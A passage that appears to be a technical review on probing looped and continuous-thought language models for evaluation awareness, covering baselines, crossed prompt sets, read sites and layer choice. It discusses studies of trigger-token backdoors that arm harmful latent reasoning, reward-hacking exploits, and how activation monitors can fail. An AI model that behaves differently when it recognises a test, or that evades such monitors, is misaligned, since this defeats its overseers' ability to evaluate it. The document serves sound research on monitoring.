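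### What later work found with the same prompts

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused Devbunova's four groups in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Before using any probe, they asked open models whether each prompt came from a test. The best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of 0.622. On these groups, Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts. So the models' own answers depend heavily on format, as the standard probe did.

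Difference-of-means probes did somewhat better on the same prompts. Across ten Gemma models, the best layer gave AUROCs between 0.631 and 0.752. It is unclear whether this is a real signal that survives the change of format, because the average over all layers was only between 0.459 and 0.601, the best layer in three models was layer 2 or 4, and the paper reports no shuffled-label score for comparison.

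Nayan and colleagues use another experiment to make a stronger claim, that the internal signal is "format-invariant". A logistic regression trained on SAD prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after rewrites that lowered Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. However, these rewrites only add a fixed block of text before or after each prompt, so the words "choice" and "choices" are still there. Since a bag of words gets 0.993 on the original prompts, one would expect a format detector to keep a high AUROC after these rewrites too.

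Their analysis of Gemma 3 1B's internals, which they call exploratory, supports the same conclusion. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that no single feature aligned closely with the probe direction, and that most of the features that differed strongly between tests and deployment responded to formatting. The only exception they could interpret responded to words such as "Statements". Its average activation was 12.3 on benchmark tests and 0.04 on casual ones.

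### A loop that added nothing

In a hidden-reasoning model, the same mistake can look like a discovery about the reasoning. A researcher might train a probe at each iteration, get excellent scores at all of them, and conclude that the loop is "thinking about" the property. *When Depth Adds Nothing* (Fatima, 2026) shows how this conclusion can be wrong in a recurrent-depth model, although the property it studies is cheating for reward rather than evaluation awareness.

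The model has only 2.3 million parameters. Fatima fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning on a task whose input sometimes leaked a way to earn the reward, then trained linear probes at every loop depth. All of them reached an AUROC of 1.0, but so did two control probes, planned in advance, on the model before reinforcement learning, and probes on the input embedding, the vectors that represent the tokens before any layer has run. A single bit recording whether the leak was present reached 0.99. The probes' success therefore did not depend on the loop or the training.

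The input already gave a perfect score, so later iterations could not improve on it. The experiment therefore can't show that loops never help, and a model about a thousandth the size of Ouro-Thinking provides little support for general claims. Fatima concludes more narrowly that the loop gives a monitor nothing extra for this kind of exploit in this architecture, and that every study that probes by depth should include an input baseline.

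The case for that baseline goes beyond her one experiment. The model computes every latent token, loop iteration and denoising step from the prompt, plus any random sampling along the way. If the label depends only on the prompt, then

I(label; hidden state) ≤ I(label; prompt)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. No amount of looping can add information about such a label. What the loop can do is rearrange the information so that a linear probe can read it. Without a score from the input, nobody can tell whether a probe at iteration 30 is reading something the model worked out or something the prompt contained all along.

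### When later states could add something

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers to follow a chain. Each prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, names a starting node and asks where a given number of hops leads. The prompt determines every node on the route, but counting its words doesn't reveal them. In a model with four layers looped eight times, linear probes could read the nodes in sequence, a few layers apart, although the training never rewarded the model for representing them. Replacing the hidden state partway through with one from a different starting point confirmed that the model was using these nodes to reach its answer.

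*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that probes could read the intermediate result of a two-step arithmetic problem across all six latent tokens of CODI, a continuous-thought model.

Both results concern computed answers on artificial tasks. The closest equivalent for evaluation awareness would be a test that the model can recognize only by combining details, such as an email that replies to a message dated the following week. Each date looks ordinary on its own, so a probe on the input embeddings would probably not detect that the scene is staged, though a later state might contain that conclusion.

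Later states could also help when the label describes what the model does in a particular run. If a model samples its output and cheats in 30 of 100 runs on one prompt, an input baseline can score only 0.5 because the input is always the same. A probe that predicts which runs the model will cheat in must be using something that arose during the run. Later states could likewise help when evidence arrives after the prompt, such as an implausible result from a tool, although the text baselines then need to include that result.

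### Building the crossed prompt set

The first step is to collect the four groups that Devbunova used, with similar numbers of prompts and similar prompt lengths in each. It helps to start from the same content where possible, and to check the rewrites for stray answers or other traces of the model that wrote them. Some of the tests should come from benchmarks that were not used to train the probe, and some of the deployment prompts should come from user collections that were also left out of training. Otherwise, a probe that no longer relies on format could still score well by recognizing the source of each prompt.

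An alternative is to use matched pairs of prompts, such as the 16 that Heidari and colleagues used. The two prompts in a pair have the same layout but differ in words that refer to testing or real use, so the probe may learn to recognise those words rather than awareness of a test.

Changing the wording can also change the result. Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of deployment, and put all 36 combinations around identical tasks. Directions from different combinations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means identical, while directions from the same combination on different tasks were almost identical. On four Qwen 2.5 models, changing only the description of deployment moved the correlation between model size and probe score from +0.94 to −0.82. The disagreement between Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek about scale could therefore come from wording alone.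 Noël estimates that about nine wordings would be enough to compare models under generous assumptions, while current practice is to use one.

The researcher should score the four groups in separate comparisons. A probe that detects only format gets an AUROC of 1 on benchmark tests against casual deployment, 0 on casual tests against benchmark-format deployment, and 0.5 whenever the formats match. Pooling the groups in equal numbers averages these scores to 0.5, the same AUROC as a probe that detects nothing.

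### Choosing the baselines

Each baseline should use the same training and test prompts as the probe, so that neither gets an advantage from the data.

**Input embeddings.** The probe should read their average over the whole prompt. Reading only the last token is a trap, because chat templates usually end every prompt with the same token. Its embedding is then identical for all prompts, and the baseline scores 0.5 however obvious the cue. For a prompt of T tokens, a linear probe with weights w on the average gives:

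score = (1/T) × Σᵥ cᵥ (w · eᵥ)

Here eᵥ is the embedding of token v and cᵥ is how often v occurs. This is a bag-of-words classifier with restricted weights, so it ignores word order.

**Bag of words and length.** A bag-of-words classifier can give each word any weight, and a version using short runs of characters, as in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), also picks up punctuation and layout. Prompt length needs its own row because it is an easy cue. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the probe's best score minus the strongest baseline, which is sensible because it prevents researchers from comparing probes only with weak baselines. Some probes comfortably beat such baselines. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-statistics classifier did significantly worse than the activation probe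 on new data.

**Shuffled labels.** The researcher scrambles the training labels, leaves the test labels alone and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and iteration. For a difference of means from n pairs, this amounts to flipping the sign of each pair at random:

w = (1/n) × Σᵢ sᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ either +1 or −1

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two activations in pair i. The resulting directions contain no information about testing, yet they can score surprisingly well. Noël applied this to the prompts that Manek had released for four Qwen 2.5 models, with two ways of formatting them. The scrambled directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores, measured as distance from 0.5. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the published AUROC of 0.690 was below the scrambled average under both formats. SAD's two groups differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them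 a little, and picking the best layer does the rest.

If the claim is that some stage of training taught the model to recognise tests, the researcher should train a fresh probe on the model from before that stage. A reused direction could fail there just because training changed the activations. If the fresh probe scores high, the signal may still be real, but it can't be attributed to the later training.

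### Reading the results

Suppose a researcher probes a hypothetical looped model that runs eight iterations per token. The researcher trains all the classifiers on the crossed set, and each comparison uses 200 test prompts and 200 deployment prompts. "Usual contrast" compares benchmark tests with casual deployment prompts, and "formats swapped" compares casual tests with deployment prompts in benchmark format.

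| Classifier | Usual contrast | Formats swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, iteration 8 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Probe, iteration 1 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Input embeddings | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Bag of words | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Prompt length | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Shuffled labels, best iteration | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Iteration 8, before reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.76 |

The first column gives no evidence of awareness, because counting words works as well as probing. In the second column, the probe at iteration 8 beats the strongest baseline, the bag of words, by 0.12. The standard error of that margin is at most about 0.04, so the margin is unlikely to be due to chance. The increase from 0.64 to 0.78 also suggests that the later iterations made some information easier for the probe to read. Reinforcement learning probably didn't create that information, since the earlier version of the model scores 0.76 and a difference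 of 0.02 is well within the noise.

If the bag of words had scored 0.77 instead, access to the model's internals would have given the probe almost no advantage. Margins can be that small in practice. For probes of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a word-based classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe on Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama. A near-tie wouldn't prove that the model is unaware of the test, because the model may recognise tests by the same words. The researcher would need prompts whose words don't reveal whether they are tests.

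## Choosing which continuous thought to probe

A probe on a continuous-thought model can read any of the latent tokens between the question and the answer, or the ordinary tokens on either side. The evidence on which token to choose comes from probes for other properties, mainly harmful reasoning and intermediate results in arithmetic.

### How Coconut and CODI reach an answer

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built Coconut by changing what a language model receives as its next input. A special start marker follows the prompt x₁, …, xₙ. If H stands for the final-layer hidden state at the last position of a sequence, the latent tokens are:

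z₁ = H(x₁, …, xₙ, start)

z₂ = H(x₁, …, xₙ, start, z₁)

zₖ₊₁ = H(x₁, …, xₙ, start, z₁, …, zₖ)

After L latent tokens, an end marker switches the model back to text, and it writes its answer y according to:

p(y | x₁, …, xₙ, start, z₁, …, z_L, end)

The model computes the first latent token, z₁, at the start marker, before it has fed any vector back to itself, so a standard transformer could compute the same thing from the same prompt. The first vector that depends on latent feedback is z₂. Some papers number the vectors, as we do here, while others number the positions, so that "latent position 1" is where the model takes in z₁ and produces z₂.

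Hao and colleagues started from a model that wrote out its reasoning, then replaced the written steps with latent tokens in stages, beginning with the first step. The loss covers only the text after the latent tokens, so a latent token can help the model predict that text without encoding the step it replaced. They also tried a classifier that decided when to stop the latent reasoning, but a fixed number of latent tokens worked about as well, and their main experiments used six.

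CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, also uses six, but each vector passes through a small two-layer network, g, before the model reads it again:

zₖ₊₁ = H(x₁, …, xₙ, start, g(z₁), …, g(zₖ))

Every step therefore has two vectors, zₖ and g(zₖ), and a probe trained on one of them has no reason to work on the other. CODI's training is different too. The same network learns to write its reasoning out (the "teacher" task) and to answer from latent tokens (the "student" task), with this loss:

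loss = α × teacher loss + β × student loss + γ × (1/M) Σₗ |h_teacher(l) − h_student(l)|

The last term compares hidden states across all M layers at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". It moves the student's state closer to the teacher's state after reading a worked solution. Without this term, GPT-2's accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 24.5%.

### What each read site offers

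| Read site | Reason to use it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Has access to the whole prompt, as on a standard transformer | Comes before any latent reasoning |
| Start marker (gives z₁) | Same, and the token is identical for every prompt | Also comes before any latent feedback |
| z₂ to z_L | A conclusion reached during latent reasoning would first appear here | The answer may not depend on them |
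| End marker | Has access to the prompt and all the latent tokens | May only repeat information from the prompt |
| Token before the answer | CODI's training concentrates the solution here | May mostly reflect the coming answer |
| First answer token | Has access to everything before it | Differs between answers, so a probe can read the answer itself |

These sites can hold different information. In the two-step arithmetic task from *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, probes found the intermediate result in all six latent positions but could not find the last number in the question at any of them. They read that number almost perfectly at the end marker and with about 85% accuracy just before the answer. The number had reached the answer without going through the latent tokens. A cue that gives away a test could take the same route, and a researcher who probed only the latent tokens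 would miss it.

### Ramjee's two triggers

The nearest thing to an evaluation-awareness probe on a continuous-thought model is a probe for harmful reasoning that the model's answer doesn't reveal. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) first built a data set, MoralChain, from 12,000 short stories about social situations, each with a moral and an immoral action. GPT-4o wrote two five-step lines of reasoning for every story. One weighs the relevant social norm and ends in the moral action, while the other considers deception and harmful options but may still end in the same action.

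Ramjee then trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, by Coconut's method on prompts that contained up to two new trigger tokens. The token T "arms" the model, meaning that it goes with immoral reasoning. The token O allows that reasoning to affect the answer. This gives four conditions:

| Condition | Triggers | Reasoning in training | Answer in training | Share of training data | Moral answers when tested |
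|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Moral | Moral | 40% | 94.2% |
| Armed | T | Immoral | Moral | 20% | 91.7% |
| Control | O | Moral | Moral | 20% | 93.8% |
| Release | T and O | Immoral | Immoral | 20% | 12.4% |

The last column covers 1,000 test stories per condition. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its verdicts matched the true labels about 92% of the time. After training, the armed model behaves almost like the baseline until O is added, as intended. Ramjee defines an armed state by this behavior, which avoids having to interpret the latent vectors.

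Ramjee trained a logistic regression for each of six latent tokens to distinguish the release condition from the control condition, which have different answers. Ramjee then tested whether the same probe could distinguish the armed condition from the baseline condition, which have nearly the same answers.

| Latent token | AUROC, release against control | AUROC, armed against baseline | Accuracy, armed against baseline |
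|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.994 | 0.951 | 89.4% |
| z₂ | 0.991 | 0.922 | 84.7% |
| z₃ | 0.987 | 0.874 | 78.3% |
| z₄ | 0.978 | 0.803 | 71.2% |
| z₅ | 0.962 | 0.724 | 64.8% |
| z₆ | 0.943 | 0.651 | 58.3% |

Ramjee calls the pattern "plan then suppress" and interprets it as the armed model first planning something harmful, then correcting itself as it settles on a moral answer. In plots of four example stories, the armed runs start near the release runs and drift towards the baseline, which fits this interpretation. Ramjee concludes that safety monitors should target the early "planning" phase.

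If this held for evaluation awareness, z₁ would be the vector to probe. But in Coconut's equations, z₁ is the hidden state at the start marker. Assuming that Ramjee numbers the vectors the same way, the best read site in the study comes before latent reasoning begins, and the "planning" took place while the model was reading the prompt.

### Is the probe reading the trigger?

Ramjee trained the probe on release against control because both contain O, so the probe cannot succeed by detecting O. But it can still succeed by detecting T, because in both pairs every positive example has T in its prompt and every negative example lacks it. A word count would score an AUROC of 1 on each pair. The probe may therefore be detecting a trace of T that is strong at z₁ and fades as the model computes further vectors, which would not require a plan or suppression.

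The behavioural results don't show whether the harmful answers come from the latent state that T induces or from T itself. Ramjee takes the contrast between control and release as proof that they come from the latent state. But T is still in the prompt when the model writes its answer, and the model can attend to it directly. Swapping the latent tokens between a control run and a release run would show which one the harmful behaviour follows.

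The probe's score could also fall at z₆ even if the armed state has not faded. The release and control conditions lead to different answers, so a probe trained on them at z₆ may learn to detect the upcoming answer. It would then fail to separate armed from baseline, where the answers match. Training a new probe at z₆ on armed against baseline would test this. If the new probe scored well, the fall in the table would reflect the original probe's failure to transfer and would not be evidence of suppression.

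To find out whether the probe reads the trigger, one would need a model that no single token arms. Suppose Ramjee's training were repeated with two arming tokens, P and Q, and the model were armed when exactly one of them was present:

| Prompt contains | State | Score from token traces alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Unarmed | 0 |
| P | Armed | p |
| Q | Armed | q |
| P and Q | Unarmed | p + q |

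A probe that only adds up traces of the tokens gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5 here, whatever p and q are. If p is positive, prompts with only P score higher than prompts with neither, but prompts with only Q score lower than prompts with both. If p is negative, both results reverse. The same holds for q, so armed prompts score higher in half the comparisons. A probe that still scored 0.95 at z₁ would have to be detecting something the model had computed from the combination. If its AUROC had still fallen at z₆, and a new probe trained there did no better, Ramjee's account would be much more convincing.

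Two smaller points also count against the "suppress" half. The last stage of training used ten latent tokens, two for each reasoning step, but Ramjee tested with six because that number separated the behaviours most clearly. In training, six latent tokens replaced only three of the five steps, so z₆ may be the middle of the model's reasoning. The AUROC at z₆ was also far above chance, at 0.651 on 1,000 armed and 1,000 baseline runs with a standard error of about 0.01, although Ramjee describes the accuracy there as near chance.

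### Latent tokens the answer doesn't need

Ramjee's explanation relies on Hao and colleagues' account of Coconut, in which early latent tokens represent several options and later ones narrow to one. That account comes from ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. In one puzzle, the most probable next concept had a probability of only 0.33 at the first step, and at the second step the model assigned 0.87 to a concept from a different branch. Hao and colleagues compare this to a search that explores many paths in parallel.

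The model may not need that search. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, then inserted the end marker early, after zero to five latent tokens. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, an easier set of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent tokens as with all six. On arithmetic, they needed some of the latent tokens to reach the same answer. An earlier workshop version of the paper gives the exact figures for GPT-2. The table shows how much of the reasoning each model needed before its answer stopped changing.

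| Model | Arithmetic | ProsQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 99% | 98% | 47% |
| Coconut | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| CODI | 54% | 4% | 0% |

Hao and colleagues' own results were consistent with this. A model trained in the same stages but without latent tokens scored 95.5% on ProsQA, compared with 97.0% for Coconut. The gap was much wider on GSM8K, where the model without latent tokens scored 21.6% and Coconut scored 34.1%.

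Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning. Since all three modes shared the same training data, any difference between them had to come from reasoning at test time. On the logic puzzles, latent reasoning and immediate answers scored within 0.4 percentage points of each other in every case. Even on arithmetic, latent tokens gave a clear benefit in only one of four models (5.9 points, for CODI on GPT-2). The early-stopping figures may therefore overstate how much the arithmetic models need their latent tokens, because a model trained with six can do worse when given two, even if it could have learned to work without them.

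Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four Coconut models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and swapped latent tokens between unrelated exam questions. Accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points. The swaps changed between 8% and 23% of answers, compared with 53% to 75% when written reasoning was swapped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's latent tokens are placeholders, but that is too general because they had trained these models on PrOntoQA, the task where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found latent tokens to be unnecessary. Training that doesn't require latent tokens is unlikely to teach a model to use them on an exam.

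Probe scores on an unused latent token are hard to interpret. A high score may only reflect information copied forward from the prompt, and a low score doesn't rule out awareness, since the model may have recognised the test while reading the prompt and stored that somewhere else. A monitor could still use such a token, because it needs only a reliable signal, whether or not the model relies on that signal. But if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the token's contents, further training could erase the signal without changing the behaviour, and the monitor would stop working with no outward sign.

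### Readable information and used information

Studies of what latent tokens encode show how far apart these two can be. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map from the latent tokens of Coconut and CODI models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to the hidden states at the ends of the matching written steps. The map raised the latent tokens' cosine similarity to those states by 0.61. They describe the latent tokens as faithful, compressed versions of the written steps. But comparing the map's outputs with raw latent tokens is a generous test, because hidden states often share a large common component, and a map that always returned the average written step might also do well.

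When Chang and colleagues removed all the latent tokens, only 10.7% of answers changed, and when they kept just the first, 8.7% did. They call the early latent tokens "causal hubs", and edits aimed at the correct answer changed up to 24.1% of answers. But since removing all the tokens changed so few answers, a linear probe could read the tokens well even where the answer hardly depends on them.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* more cleanly separates where an intermediate result can be decoded from where it affects the answer, using a three-layer CODI model that does modular arithmetic. The researchers replaced the activations at one position with those from a problem with a different intermediate result. At the start marker, this switched the prediction to the other problem's answer in 90.1% of cases. The figure was 80.1% at the first latent position, 71.5% at the second, 0.5%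 at the fifth and zero at the sixth. A probe at the sixth position would have decoded the intermediate result accurately, even though the copy there no longer affected the answer.

Results on longer problems suggest another ordinary explanation for Ramjee's falling scores. On problems with four or more steps, the same kind of model usually kept only the last one or two intermediate results in readable form. A model limited to six vectors may drop an early conclusion simply because it is working on later steps. Early evaluation awareness could disappear in the same way, and a probe on the last latent token would miss it.

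The most important position also varies between models. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, replaced one latent token at a time with zeros in Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. In several of them, the token that mattered most was in the middle of the chain. Zeroing a token changed 10% to 20% of arithmetic answers, or more, in several models, but mostly changed fewer than 10% of answers to commonsense questions. Recognising a test is probably closer to a commonsense judgement than to arithmetic, so there is reason to expect little from any single latent token.

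Neighbouring latent tokens can also differ sharply. Shen and colleagues noticed that CODI's intermediate results were separated by latent tokens with no apparent meaning, which they suspect are placeholders while the model computes the next result. Averaging over all the latent tokens, as some probes do over a prompt, would mix the informative vectors with those of the apparently meaningless tokens.

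### A rule for choosing sites

Since nobody has compared read sites for evaluation awareness, the following rule is an inference from the studies of arithmetic, logic puzzles and planted harmful reasoning:

**Always probe the start marker and the token just before the answer. Probe later latent tokens only as far as the model's behaviour depends on them.**

To find out how far that is, the researcher can run the test prompts with the end marker inserted after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to L latent tokens. They should measure a behaviour that awareness might change, such as how often the model cheats, because the accuracy of its answers may depend on different tokens. Suppose the model cheats in 30% of runs with up to two latent tokens and in 10% with three or more. Something that happens by the third token reduces cheating, possibly the model recognising the test. The researcher should then train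 separate probes on z₂ and z₃ and use other prompts to choose between them. Some of the change may come from the disruption of stopping early, so it helps to check that the model's answers are still coherent.

A probe on z₃ provides no evidence that latent reasoning contributed anything unless it outscores a probe on the start marker, on prompts where the input baselines fail. If removing every latent token leaves the behaviour unchanged, the researcher can treat the model much like a standard transformer and work on better prompts instead.

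## Choosing the layer and iteration in recurrent-depth models

Probing a recurrent-depth model requires choosing both a layer and an iteration. Nobody has compared these read sites for evaluation awareness. The relevant studies of recurrent-depth models mostly examined how early the next-word prediction stabilizes and what information a given readout can recover from the hidden states.

### How Huginn and Ouro run their loops

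Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, call Huginn's two opening layers the prelude, its four repeated layers the core and its two closing layers the coda. For a prompt x and r iterations, the model computes:

e = P(x)

s₀ = random noise

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r

p = C(s_r)

The prelude P turns the prompt into vectors e. At each iteration, the core R joins e to the previous state, multiplies the result by a matrix to reduce it to the usual 5,280 entries, and passes it through its four layers. The coda C turns the last state into probabilities for the next token. During training, Geiping and colleagues drew a random number of iterations for each sequence, about 32 on average and occasionally far more, and penalised errors only in the final output.

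Ouro-2.6B has no separate opening or closing layers. It loops its whole stack of 48:

h₀ = E(x)

hₜ = M(hₜ₋₁), for t = 1, …, 4

pₜ = U(hₜ)

E looks up the token embeddings, M is the stack and U converts a state into next-token probabilities. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied a loss after every iteration, which pushed each iteration to end in a state that already gives a usable prediction. They also trained a small exit gate to estimate after each iteration whether the model should stop. Training began with eight iterations but became unstable, so they switched to four for the rest.

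### Loops that carry the prompt and loops that re-read it

Huginn's core receives the prompt at every iteration, as e, while Ouro's stack receives it only once, as h₀, and after that has only its own state. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) calls the first design a re-read loop and the second a carry loop, and compares eight models of both kinds. The last column below is the number of layers in the loop times the number of iterations run in that paper.

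| Model | Loop | Layers in loop | Iterations in training | Iterations in the study | Read sites per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B (base and Thinking) | Carry | 24 | 4 | 6 | 144 |
| Ouro-2.6B (base and Thinking) | Carry | 48 | 4 | 6 | 288 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | Carry | 25 | Up to 20 | 20 | 500 |
| Parcae-1.3B | Re-read | 8 | Random, mean 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Huginn (3.5B) | Re-read | 4 | Random, mean 32 | 16 | 64 |
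| Rec-OLMo | Re-read | 6 | Random, mean 16 | 16 | 96 |

A one-number version of the loop shows why the difference matters. Let the state be x, let the prompt enter as e, and let each iteration compute

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b·e

After t iterations the state is

xₜ = aᵗ·x₀ + b·e·(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a)

With a = 0.5, only 0.4% of the starting state is left after eight iterations. This is harmless in a re-read loop, because x₀ was noise and the state has settled at 2·b·e, which depends only on the prompt. In a carry loop, b is zero and x₀ is the prompt, so the same decay would remove almost all the information about the prompt. A carry loop therefore has to preserve its state. Real loops are nonlinear and far more complicated, but experiments on Huginn fit this account well.

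Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ran Huginn for 16 iterations and, partway through, replaced the e of one prompt with the e of another that differed by one word. The model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the swap came as late as iteration 12. The old answer faded from the state within about two iterations. When they scaled e down to a quarter or less, the output degraded badly, even if they scaled it only for the last four iterations. Huginn's state seems to keep information for only about two iterations, and anything that lasts longer does so because the model recomputes it from the prompt.

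Information about the context should therefore be available at almost any iteration of Huginn after the first few. The giveaway words in the prompt enter the loop again at each iteration, so a high probe score at iteration 16 would not mean that the model recognised a test at iteration 3 and kept that information in its state. This is one more reason to score the input embeddings alongside the probe. In Ouro, later iterations can use only what has survived in the states, perhaps in a changed form, since Wang and Reid found that each iteration re-encodes what the previous one passed on.

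Olszowiec and colleagues tested the two designs by adding random noise to the state from which the loop starts. With noise four times as large as the state, every carry model produced broken text or fluent writing on unrelated subjects such as Python, which they call "prompt amnesia". Noise fifty times as large barely changed the re-read models' rates of broken text and refusals. The comparison is uneven, as they partly acknowledge, because a re-read loop starts from noise anyway and the experiment left e untouched, whereas in a carry model the noise altered the prompt itself. They also added the noise only at the last prompt position. The model could still attend to the rest of the prompt, so erasure of the prompt is unlikely to fully explain the carry models' failures.

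### Why the layer matters

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 iterations and measured how far each layer's output was from its final value. The outputs settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama model. Each layer's output settled at its own value, so the hidden state repeated the same cycle with each iteration.

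Two layers, B₁ and B₂, are enough to show why. Suppose the loop has stopped changing the state x, so that B₂(B₁(x)) = x, and call the state between the layers y = B₁(x). Then

B₁(B₂(y)) = B₁(B₂(B₁(x))) = B₁(x) = y

Once the loop has settled, layer 2's hidden state at iteration 12 is almost identical to its state at iteration 13, but may be very different from layer 3's. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a GPT-2-sized model with three separately looped regions. The changes within a loop shrank within five to ten iterations, while the changes from one region to the next stayed larger.

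Ouro was the exception, as Blayney and colleagues found that its state kept drifting, but they tested only the 1.4B version. Olszowiec and colleagues used a looser criterion, counting a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first. By that measure, 93% to 96% of tokens settled in Ouro-2.6B and only 10% to 19% in Ouro-1.4B, so carry loops can settle. The drift may not be due only to the missing prompt input, because the way Ouro arranges its normalisation steps may also contribute. When Blayney and colleagues tried untrained 12-layer networks, re-reading the input stabilised most of them, but not those with Ouro's arrangement.

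Huginn's four core layers differ so much that a readout can work on one and fail on the next. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of translating Huginn's hidden states into words, using 100 small arithmetic problems. The "logit lens" applies the model's output matrix directly, while the "coda lens" first runs the state through Huginn's two closing layers. The logit lens mostly gave numbers on the first three core layers, but on the fourth it gave words like "unity" and "friendships". The coda lens gave numbers for nearly every fourth-layer state, but words like "answer" and "clarification" for the first layer.

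The coda lens found the numbers at the fourth layer, so they were present there in a form that the logit lens couldn't read. Lu and colleagues suggest that this layer is unusual because its output goes to both the next iteration and the coda, and they advise assessing each layer separately. Wang and Reid got a different ranking on eight chat prompts, where the logit lens gave the correct next token more probability at the fourth layer of each iteration than at the other three. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, which may explain the conflict, but their results leave no good reason to prefer one of the four layers in advance.

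A linear probe has an advantage over both lenses because researchers fit it to the layer and iteration it will read. Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer and iteration to pick the right answers to school science questions, using the average activation over all tokens. In general, the probes did best in the middle layers, and in Huginn they improved greatly over the first ten or so iterations before levelling off. In each new iteration, Ouro's early layers turn the state from a next-word prediction back into something more abstract. Zhu and colleagues saw a related pattern in Ouro-1.4B, where their probes for the model's yes-or-no answers improved within an iteration, then lost some of the gain at the start of the next. Plotted from layer application 1 to 96, the scores form a sawtooth, and someone looking for a single best depth could easily miss that the rise and fall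 repeats.

### How much happens after the first iteration

The choice of iteration would hardly matter if the model's computation were complete after the first one. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the most likely next token after every iteration and found when it stopped changing. In six of the eight models (the four Ouro versions, Parcae and Rec-OLMo), 76% to 89% of answer tokens were final after the first iteration. In LoopUS, only 33% were final after the first iteration, but 96% were after the second. Only Huginn showed a gradual increase, from 33% after the first iteration to 90% somewhere between the eighth and eleventh of 16.

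Ouro's later iterations still matter. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro-2.6B-Thinking scored 19% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, with one iteration and 76% with four. Many tokens in a solution are easy to predict from the preceding text, which the full loop had generated in Olszowiec and colleagues' measurements. The tokens that still change after the first iteration probably include the ones the solution depends on.

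The state also keeps changing after the most likely next token has settled. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73% to 88% of the total change in the output probabilities came after that point. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) likewise reports that intermediate answers in Huginn and Ouro-1.4B can match the final one while their scores are still changing. A model could therefore settle on its next token at iteration 1 but represent the scenario as staged only in later iterations.

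Some evidence suggests that the first iteration is too early for a model to have drawn on the whole prompt. Olszowiec and colleagues gave models passages that stated the answer to a question and measured how much attention the last prompt token gave that answer in the last layer of the loop. At iteration 1, no model gave the answer more attention than it would have received if attention were spread evenly over the text. In Ouro-1.4B, attention to the answer then rose 16-fold within two iterations, to about twice the even level. Huginn reached that level more slowly. Attention to the answer never rose above the even level in Parcae and Rec-OLMo, and in LoopUS it shifted away from the answer. If the only sign that a prompt is a test is a detail many sentences back, iteration 1 of Ouro or Huginn would be a poor place to probe for evaluation awareness.

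The evidence is mixed on whether a subtler clue needs more iterations. Wang and Reid found that Ouro did not represent "Italy" in a riddle about a boot-shaped country until the second iteration, but represented an easier fact by the end of the first. Olszowiec and colleagues saw almost no difference between the easiest and hardest levels of a maths benchmark. These results are compatible, because averaging over every token of a solution would hide a delay at the one difficult token. However, Wang and Reid used only a few hand-picked examples.

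The evidence about Ouro is clearer beyond the trained depth. Olszowiec and colleagues measured how well each iteration predicted the next word of the prompt. The base models did best at iteration 3 or 4, and running Ouro-1.4B to iteration 6 lowered its accuracy from 0.605 to 0.580. The Thinking versions mostly did best at iteration 1 or 2. Zhu and colleagues tested whole problems and found that Ouro-2.6B-Thinking fell from 76% on OlympiadBench at four iterations to 39% at eight. Yet over the same range, Ouro became safer in their tests of harmful requests. Extra iterations can therefore change the behaviour that testers care about while making the model less capable.

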